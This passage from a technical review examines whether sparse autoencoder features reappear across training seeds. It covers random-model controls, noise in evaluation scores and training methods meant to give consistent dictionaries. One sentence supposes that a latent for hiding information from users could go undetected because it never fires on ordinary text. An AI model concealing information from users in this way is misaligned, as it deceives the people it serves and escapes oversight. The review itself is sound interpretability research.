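The contrast fades quickly as features become more stable. Among features that reappeared in 5 to 10% of runs, "phrase" already appeared in 20.5% of explanations and "starting" in only 8.2%.

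Some unstable features seem to group word fragments arbitrarily. For example, the explanation of one feature lists words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". But an explainer may describe the spelling when it finds no common meaning, so some of these descriptions could reflect a failure to explain the feature.

### Interpretable features that most runs miss

Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, but its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seems to respond to characters inside longer words. Another, with a score of 0.91, fires on definite articles and other words common in legal and formal text. Its match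 had a cosine similarity of 0.27 and responds to punctuation and short connecting words.

These are extreme cases, because Paulo and Belrose looked for pairs with a high score in the first run and a low score in the second. They are still evidence that a single run can miss features a person would recognise. All three published low-similarity examples concern legal text, so the second run may have covered the same material with different latents.

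Unstable features on GPT-2 often had passable explanations too, with about 1,020 of the roughly 1,600 having detection scores above 0.7. That threshold is easy to reach because the features fire in most of the contexts in that test, so a model that always predicted activity could pass. Paulo and Belrose used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so their scores are stronger evidence.

### How frequency affects agreement

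Rare features agree less across runs, as Song and colleagues found for matched pairs on Pythia-160M:

| Activations per million tokens | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.8% |
| 2.4 to 54 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 15.6% |
| 54 to 1,200 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 61.6% |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 21.8% |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.2% |

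The wide spread in the first two rows means that some rare features match very well. A higher frequency doesn't guarantee a match either. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent latents had matches in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than some latents with matches in all eight.

Poorly matched latents usually represent different concepts, rather than the same concept in different directions. Song and colleagues compared explanations for pairs of latents with cosines of about 0.1, and the average similarity rating was only 1.71 out of 10. Several latents together could still represent the same concepts in both runs.

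### Shared regions of activation space

Suppose one run learns three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and another run learns the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. In both runs, nonnegative combinations of the directions reach every point in the plane. But the highest cosine between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is 0.5, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold.

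Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern on GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies, using the effective rank

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder directions. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, and unequal ones give less. In samples of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of about 0.65 times the dimension of the space, or 498 out of 768, compared with 0.81, or 620, for stable features.

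The main subspace of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own main subspace did.

This result needs some caution because the subspaces are large. Even a random 498-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction. Two runs could also share a subspace simply because GPT-2's activations vary most there.

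A second test is harder to explain that way. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions. For features that never reappeared, it reached an F1 score of about 0.73, whereas calling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. It did almost as well on a run it had not seen. The unstable features of different runs therefore lie in a recognisable common region, and most stable features lie outside it.

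The synthetic features in a common plane show that runs can represent the same content along different axes, but a shared region doesn't prove that this is all that differs between runs. Some evidence also suggests that less repeatable directions are useful. When the researchers briefly trained dictionaries built from recurring features, some of those features moved toward directions that reappeared less often.

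### Concepts with more than one dimension

A concept that takes a range of values could produce such shared regions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts such as temperature, colour, year and day of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for these concepts lie along curves or surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the model appears to use this geometry.

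An SAE can represent a loop with a small, fixed group of latents that span the plane containing it, where the mix of activations gives the position on the loop. It can also use latents that each cover one stretch of the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. Neither method determines a unique set of latents, because the axes spanning the plane can be rotated and the boundaries between tiles can shift. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may therefore give different but equally valid decompositions.

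The SAEs trained on Llama needed far more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, and many of those latents were partly redundant, covering overlapping stretches of it. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

This account explains why two runs could differ without either being wrong. But the main experiments vary the type, width and sparsity of the SAE, not the seed, so they don't show that latents for days or years are the ones that change between runs. The unstable features on GPT-2 are mostly described as word fragments. The account would cover them only if information about spelling had a similar multidimensional structure, which is possible, but these experiments don't test it.

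If the account is right, researchers need to interpret latents in groups. Decoder similarity was a poor way to find the groups, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Grouping latents by whether they tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better.

### Whether a correct set of features exists

If several decompositions are valid, no single list of features is the correct one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

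The evidence on completeness comes from adding latents from one SAE to another. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no counterpart in an SAE half its size. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed real information.

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, to test whether that SAE's latents are atomic. One meta-SAE, trained on 49,152 decoder directions, broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the explanations of such parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what a latent represents may lie outside its listed parts.

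This evidence concerns dictionary size. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size, so their results are weak evidence of seed dependence, though later papers often cite them for it.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues for the opposite view. It proves that if activations are built from a sparse dictionary whose features combine in sufficiently varied ways, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice as many active features.

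An example from Leask and colleagues shows where the two views differ. Six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active, so a sparsity penalty favours them. But a "blue square" direction fixes the ratio of blueness to squareness, so it can't reproduce both strengths if they vary independently. In that case, the uniqueness theorem rules out the nine-latent dictionary. If the ratio never changes, the theorem's conditions fail and the nine latents reproduce the strengths exactly. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how feature strengths vary in real models, which neither set of experiments measures directly.

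Breaking latents down doesn't settle which ones are basic. Leask and colleagues describe latents in a large SAE as mixtures of simpler ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* instead splits a "transform" latent from a small SAE (4,096 latents) into latents from a larger one (131,072 latents), including one for the Transformers films and one for electrical transformers.

The theory also suggests why some features are unstable even if a correct dictionary exists. It guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with the combined frequency of all those the SAE has no room for, so different runs could keep different rarer features. If this fully explained instability, frequency should predict stability well.

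### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues tested how well six statistics computed from a single SAE predict whether a feature is stable. They report AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. On Pythia-70m with $k=64$, firing frequency alone scored 0.61. Neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, scored 0.82. All six statistics together scored 0.87. These scores cover only features that matched in both of the other runs or in neither, which makes the task easier than predicting stability for every feature.

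On GPT-2, frequency alone scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Gerasimov and colleagues found a frequency gap on the same model, but the two results may be compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues reported averages, which a few very common stable features could raise without changing how a typical pair ranks, and Lim and colleagues left out the rarest features.

Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear between runs, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find an isolated direction, and a crowded region to leave room for directions to rotate.

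A crowded feature has more neighbours that could be mistaken for its counterpart, so the researchers checked that matching by cosine had not produced this result. The activations of matched features agreed most closely in the most crowded regions, with a median correlation of 0.95. When the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary, crowding no longer predicted how well features matched.

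Their preferred explanation is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent, while isolated features may be artifacts of the random initialization. Another of their results suggests why the directions of crowded features need not vary between runs. Neighbouring latents in the same dictionary rarely fired together, with a median correlation of at most 0.03. Runs can settle on different axes for features that are active together, but when only one of several similar features is active at a time, its direction can be learned directly from the data.

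Crowding may also separate trained latents from those that have barely moved from their random starting directions, because those latents would be isolated. After 50 million tokens, when only 15% of the labelled features were stable, the six statistics predicted stability even better, with an AUROC of 0.94.

The result is compatible with the finding that unstable features share a smaller subspace, although one might expect them to be crowded there. A subspace with an effective rank of about 500 still has plenty of room for 1,600 directions to stay well apart.

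A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m scored 0.85 on the 160M Pythia model and 0.82 on the 410M model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, but 0.41, worse than chance, without rescaling. A researcher could use such a predictor to choose which features to check with new seeds. Lim and colleagues did not test what the features do in the model, so the predictor gives no information about that.

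### When a small average effect still matters

The masking results show that unstable features have little effect on average, but not that each one is unimportant. A feature's effect on average loss is roughly how often it fires times its effect when it does. If a feature fires on one token in a million and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.000002. A feature that fires on 0.44% of tokens and changes the loss on each by only 0.01 has 22 times the average effect.

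Changing a single latent can affect a model's output much more on some kinds of input than on others. *SAFER* (2025) multiplied the activation of one safety-related latent by five in a reward model, which scores possible responses from a language model. The score of the preferred response rose by 1.04 on average across 20 safety examples, but by only 0.02 across 20 examples of general chat. A test set made up mostly of chat would have hidden almost all of the effect. The experiment was small and didn't test whether the latent was stable.

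Reconstruction error can be concentrated in the same way. Leask and colleagues examined a latent for "make sure" that existed in their 1,536-latent SAE but not in their 768-latent one. The smaller SAE's error was higher than the larger one's by 0.77 on inputs where the latent fired and by 0.48 on inputs where it was inactive.

Stability studies can miss rare features. Lim and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. A cutoff at that rate would remove the two rarest groups of features in Song and colleagues' data, which contain 16% of the matched pairs. Song and colleagues warn that ranking features by consistency could lead researchers to overlook infrequent behaviours, low-resource languages and minority groups.

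The objection doesn't show that unstable features are trustworthy. A rare feature that appears in only one run may still be an accident of that run, and most of the unstable features on GPT-2 look like word fragments rather than anything dangerous. But dismissing a particular feature requires measuring its effect on inputs where it fires. A feature for hiding information from a user might never fire on ordinary web text, in which case masking it there would change nothing, even if it had a large effect on other inputs.

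## Controls with random models and random dictionaries

One way to test a measure is to apply it where there is nothing to find. If an SAE scores as well on an untrained language model as on a trained one, a high score can't show that training produced the features. Some researchers call this a dead-salmon test, after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Researchers can randomize the language model and train the SAE as usual, or keep the trained model and fix part of the SAE at random values.

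### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with these alternatives:

- the same architecture with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, with or without the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
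- the model's own weights from before the first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

With noise embeddings, the same word never looks the same twice, so no explanation based on the text should work.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents, and the researchers computed fuzzing scores. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for noise embeddings were near chance. On the 70-million-parameter model, random weights scored lower than trained weights. Earlier comparisons on one-layer transformers and chess-playing models also found differences between trained and random models.

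Text itself may explain the overlap. Any given word is rare, so the input to a language model is already sparse. Suppose that the input vectors are $h=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse code and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wh=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

The feature directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the code stays the same, so an SAE could still find a latent for each common word. Real layers are nonlinear, but in a small test, passing word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to encode sparsely. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect dominates in a full transformer.

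An explanation can be correct even if the model has learned nothing. If a latent fires on "the", saying so predicts its activity well in either a trained or a random model. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens a latent responded to, which they measured by the entropy of its activations over tokens. This entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents stayed close to single-word detectors.

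Other interpretability researchers seem to have accepted the result as valid but attributed it partly to the explanation pipeline. The source for this is a second-hand summary, by a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, of replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged but randomized part of the SAE. Their synthetic experiments had already shown that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most features. On real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first freezes the decoder at its random starting directions, and the second freezes the encoder at its random starting weights. The third uses a "soft-frozen" decoder, which can move as long as each column keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

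The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing tests how well one or five latents predict a concept such as a text's language. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
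|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's headline figures compare trained SAEs with the best baseline for each metric. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric, and the soft-frozen baseline scores well below it on probing with five latents. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

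"Near random" also allows more learning than it suggests. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a column turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the nearest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature, but turning toward the feature can raise it to 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen column has almost no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to an arbitrary feature, but the column could still learn a large component in that feature's direction. Their stricter tests partly answer this objection. When they required a cosine of 0.95, which caps the similarity to a typical feature at about 0.40, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681.

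Causal editing can still work under these restrictions because the test learns which latents to swap and can choose many at once. The test measures whether some group of latents carries a fact, not whether any single latent represents it.

Latents remain interpretable with a frozen decoder because the explanation score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Chanin also showed that the score depends on when latents fire by shuffling the decoder columns of a trained Gemma SAE, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but wrote in another latent's direction. He also tested a fully random SAE with the same average number of active latents.

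| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 datasets reduced to 3 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The shuffle did not change the probing and explanation scores, so they can't support a claim about decoder directions. Both scores were lower for the random SAE, but without this control, readers could easily mistake a probing accuracy of 0.744 for a weak but real result.

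### Stability on a random model

Gerasimov and colleagues applied the random-model control to feature stability. They trained SAEs from different seeds on a randomly initialized GPT-2, using the same settings as on the trained model. The SAEs on the trained model kept a large share of stable features across a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random model, the stable share was far smaller, and most features were unstable.

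Explanation scores on the random model could still be high, perhaps partly because the test is lenient. Always answering "active" would score about 0.86.

Random models yield latents that are explainable but not repeatable, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. An untrained model has not learned to group particular tokens together, so different runs could cover different tokens or combine them differently. Each latent could then have a good explanation even though the choice of latents was arbitrary.

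Stability therefore tests whether the data and the training method lead back to the same latent, which explanation scores do not measure. It should also expose soft-frozen dictionaries. If two runs with unrelated starting directions both turn a column as far as possible toward the same feature, each column has a cosine of about 0.67 with the feature but only about $0.67^2=0.45$ with the other column, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7.

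The evidence for this advantage is still limited because the control covers only one architecture. A random model with few tokens and many latents might produce very stable single-word detectors.

### Noise in the scores

A score can pass these controls on average and still be too noisy to compare two similar SAEs. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, by running each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with different evaluation seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation across those runs, a difference between two single runs is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds about $3.9s$. That threshold was 0.008 for the larger probing suite and 0.016 for explanation scores. Targeted probe perturbation removes latents to damage one classifier but not related ones. At one common setting, its threshold was 0.083 and its average score was 0.094.

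The explanation threshold assumes 1,000 latents. With 200, the standard deviation rose from about 0.004 to 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents per SAE in a single run, so their gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is about twice the typical noise in such a difference. This result doesn't clearly show either that the trained SAE was better or that the two SAEs were equal.

The SAE's training seed adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would in effect be choosing a design by its seed.

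Scores for individual latents are much less reliable than averages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same latents while changing one part of the explanation pipeline at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is near 1 if latents keep their scores and near 0 if the differences are mostly noise. Values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

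| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation scores compare a latent's real activations with those a language model predicts from the explanation. For both simulation and detection scores, rewording the explanation mattered little, but choosing new example texts changed the ranking of latents almost completely. The ten best latents on one draw of texts overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score, less than the pipeline choices combined.

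A correlation may be low because some latents really are clearer on one kind of text than another, or because all latents are about equally interpretable, so that even small errors explain most of the differences in their scores. But van der Ben and colleagues found similar instability between two collections of general web text, where such specialisation is a less likely cause.

These results are compatible with the small noise in Chanin's averages. If each latent's score had an independent error of 0.1, the average over 1,000 latents would typically be off by 0.003. The comparison of trained and random transformers also uses averages, so unreliable fuzzing scores for single latents don't invalidate it. Unreliable scores are a greater problem for hand-picked examples. Paulo and Belrose selected their most striking unmatched latents partly for high explanation scores, and some of those scores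 would probably fall on new texts.

### Reproducible does not mean correct

Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents could have low noise and still measure the wrong thing. Similarly, a dictionary can be repeatable even if its directions aren't concepts the model uses. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, even when the activations come from a random model. Two SAEs trained with the same seed, data and settings should also agree almost perfectly, however poor their features are.

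Changing the seed removes one source of false agreement but leaves others. The architecture can make the same error likely in every run. For example, an SAE with too few active latents learns mixtures of correlated features. The training text can also bias every run toward the same common words and patterns, so two runs could agree on the frequent features and both miss the rare ones.

Every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between its adjacent layers depended on that seed. If so, the matches could be misleading as evidence that a feature persists from one layer to the next. If SAEs of the same size start from identical weights, latent 12 at one layer begins in the same direction as latent 12 at the next.

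That starting direction can create a match by itself. Suppose two latents each keep a cosine of $c$ with their common starting direction, and everything they learn is unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then about $c^2$, so any $c$ above 0.84 produces a match at the 0.7 threshold. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder columns in a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B had moved little after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Gemma Scope SAEs use the same architecture, but this finding doesn't establish how close their latents were to their starting directions at the end of training.

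The usual chance baselines would not detect matches that arise only because the SAEs for two layers share an initialization. Comparing two random dictionaries, or randomly rotating one of the real ones, removes the effect of the shared initialization along with any real correspondence, so the observed matches still look far better than chance. An unusually high number of matched latents with the same index would be a warning sign. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed would test this directly, because matches that depend on the shared initialization should disappear, while features that persist between layers should still match.

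## Training methods meant to give consistent dictionaries

The easiest way to make two SAEs agree is to start them from the same weights. If they also train on the same data in the same order, the second run just repeats the first, and their agreement doesn't make the dictionary more trustworthy.

### Imposed and discovered agreement

Agreement between runs can be imposed by a training method that builds the same directions into every run, or discovered when runs with different starting points learn the same directions from the data. Imposed agreement can be perfect even when the directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with frozen decoders as a control, and two such SAEs frozen at the same random directions would have a PW-MCC of exactly 1, even though frozen decoders reconstruct activations much worse than trained ones.

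Agreement can also rise because the comparison has become easier. A smaller dictionary, fewer active latents or longer training usually raises the share of features that match, and near-copies of a latent raise the average cosine. A fair test of a new method should therefore match the baseline's reconstruction error, sparsity and amount of computation, and keep the number of live latents similar. It should redraw everything random in each run, including any reference directions the method uses. It should count matched features and duplicates, compare activations, and measure recovery on synthetic data. The comparisons below only partly meet these conditions.

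### Reference directions

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where dictionary directions can point. As Choi and colleagues describe the method, it first summarizes the activations by cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and then learns the dictionary from these. Each direction has to stay within the region the data span, which means that it is a weighted average of the centres:

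$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}c_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

This leaves separate runs less room to differ. But if all runs use the same cluster centres, part of their agreement comes from those shared centres, so a fair test would recompute the clusters with a new seed for each run.

Fel and colleagues reported better consistency on vision models, but two other groups had trouble reusing the method. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with it on text activations, and Choi and colleagues couldn't get stable results on two vision and two language models. Both groups left it out of their comparisons.

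Feature anchoring, proposed by Tang and colleagues, pins a few latents to directions that the researcher already trusts. It adds a penalty to the SAE loss,

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\|e_i-w_i\|^2+\|d_i-w_i\|^2\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th anchor, and $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder row and decoder column of latent $i$.

Anchoring some features can help identify the others. In the earlier example with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, four latents and $k=2$, a family of rotated dictionaries had zero loss. Now suppose one latent is fixed at $(1,0)$, encoder rows equal decoder columns, and activations can't be negative. The fixed latent already reconstructs $(1,0)$, so any other latent that fires on that feature adds error. The other latents therefore can't have a positive first coordinate. To reconstruct $(0,1)$, the first coordinates of the active latents must cancel, which is possible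 only if they are all zero. Zero loss therefore requires a latent at exactly $(0,1)$.

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is absent from 99% of samples. The SAEs have 16,000 latents, and a true feature counts as recovered if its inner product with some encoder row exceeds 0.95 in absolute value. The anchors are a random subset of the true features, and the scores cover only the remaining ones.

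| Model | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered nothing either way. The gains in the table are small but consistent, and they don't come from counting the anchors again, because the anchored features were excluded. However, nobody has a set of true features to use as anchors for a language model. The test also measures recovery, not agreement between seeds.

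For a more realistic test, Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the mean embeddings of 30 classes as anchors. The TopK SAE's recovery rose from 0% to 24%, and its average best match from 0.52 to 0.85. But the "true" features in this test are also class means, so the score measures similarity to the same kind of direction that the penalty adds. In describing this test, Tang and colleagues don't mention leaving the anchored classes out of the score, although those 30 classes could account for at most 3 of the 24 points.

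A larger concern is that class means overlap, because each contains much of the average embedding of all images. If two class means each have a cosine of 0.9 with that average and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.81. A latent anchored to one class would then score well on hundreds of others. ImageNet also has many closely related classes, such as dog breeds. Anchoring latents only to the overall average would show how much of the improvement comes from this overlap. As it stands, the CLIP result is weak evidence that anchoring finds features the model uses.

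### Weight penalties

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Because the decoder columns have a fixed length, the penalty in effect acts only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, the share of live latents that passed the strict test for shared features rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds.

The penalty also left most of the dictionary's latents dead. At $k=40$, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than about 330 to about 600, a much smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. The study suggests that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would probably learn similar features, but did not train one.

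The baseline SAEs, trained without the penalty, also agreed unusually poorly across seeds. Fewer than 10% of their decoder directions had a match above 0.7, and the penalty raised this to only about 50%. Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at the same layer of a nearly identical model, using SAEs with half as many latents. Differences in training length or other settings could explain the gap, but the penalty may help much less when SAEs already agree well across seeds.

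The study also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the language model generates text. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but these rates cover only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had a valid explanation, compared with 185 of the 300 sampled with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the 13.0% rate to 8.0%.

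### Ordered latents and target firing rates

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, put the latents in a fixed order and train increasingly long initial segments of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation. A linear autoencoder shows why this can help. Suppose that the data have variance 5 along one axis and 3 along the other, and that two perpendicular hidden directions are rotated by an angle $\theta$ from these axes. Together they reconstruct everything, whatever the angle. The first direction alone leaves an error of

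$$8-(5\cos^2\theta+3\sin^2\theta)=3+2\sin^2\theta.$$

Adding this error to the loss makes $\theta=0$ the best angle and removes the free rotation. If both variances were 4, the error would be 4 at every angle, so the ordering would not help. The ordering also selects the directions that explain the most variance, which may not correspond to concepts.

Results for related SAEs are mixed. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 71.6% of its features were stable at an explained variance of 0.876. For ordinary TopK, 56.0% were stable at 0.882 and 61.9% at 0.862, so worse reconstruction doesn't explain the advantage. Choi and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, another nested design, were less consistent than TopK. Their average matched cosine was 0.37 on CLIP, against 0.67 for TopK, and 0.62 on Pythia-160M, against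 0.74.

Group Bias Adaptation, from Chen and colleagues, controls how often latents fire. It divides them into ten groups with target frequencies between 0.1% and 10% of tokens. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the biases of latents that fire more often than their target and raises those of latents that almost never fire. Each group is meant to specialize in features that occur at about its target frequency.

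On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and gave more consistent features across three seeds. An L1 penalty gave even more consistent features in three of four comparisons, but reconstructed activations less well. These comparisons cover only the latents with the strongest or most selective activations, the top 0.3% or 0.05% of about 66,000 (roughly 200 or 33 latents), so they don't measure how repeatable the rest of the dictionary is.

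Another option is to change how the loss weights errors. Gerasimov and colleagues gave errors more weight in directions where activations vary little. With full reweighting, an error along a direction of variance 1 counts about 100 times as much as an equal error along a direction of variance 100. Stronger reweighting could reduce the share of unstable features, but explained variance fell substantially.

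### Signed activations and less overlap

Nelson and colleagues change the SAE in three steps. First, they allow negative activations and keep the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite.

They then penalize overlap among the $2k$ highest-scoring latents for each input. For a set $S$ of columns with length 1, the penalty is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|}-1,\qquad G_S=D_S^TD_S,$$

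which is zero if the columns are perpendicular. For two columns with a cosine of 0.6, it is 0.36. The last step replaces the one-pass encoder with one that corrects its scores over five passes.

On synthetic data with 4,096 random features, the three changes together raised the mean matched cosine from 0.61 to 0.999. Much of that came from the first step, which alone reached 0.94. The true strengths could be negative, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M the same steps had different effects:

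| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean matched cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 40% |
| Signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 63% |
| Also the overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 53% |
| Also the multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 38% |

The simplest change gave the most agreement but raised reconstruction error by about 7%. It may also make latents harder to interpret, because negative activations need their own interpretation. The overlap penalty lowered agreement on both measures. But when Nelson and colleagues used a slower search instead of the encoder to compute the codes, overlap was 47% with the penalty, compared with 40% for the signed SAE. So the penalty had improved the dictionary, but the one-pass encoder's codes didn't benefit from the improvement.

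### Solving for each code separately

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder altogether. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), avoids the amortization gap by computing a separate code for every input during training. It repeats four steps:

- With the dictionary fixed, find nonnegative activations that minimize half the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.
- Keep the selected latents and refit their activations without the penalty, which had made them too small.
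- Measure how similar each active latent is to its nearest active neighbour, and penalize pairs that are too close.
- With the activations fixed, update the dictionary.

In the earlier example with the activation vector $(2,3)$, the one-pass encoder selected a suitable pair of latents but overshot. With an L1 weight of 0.4, the first step gives those latents activations of 0.11 and 3.11. Refitting raises them to the exact solution, 0.33 and 3.33.

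Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on 16 synthetic datasets, which had 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16. When the features were equally frequent, the mean cosine between TopK's latents and the true features fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest, which is close to chance.

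The better codes have to be part of training, as another experiment shows. Choi and colleagues kept trained TopK dictionaries fixed and recomputed the codes. The correlation with the true activations rose from 0.86 to 0.95 with 3,072 features, but stayed at 0.02 with 12,288 features because the dictionary itself was wrong.

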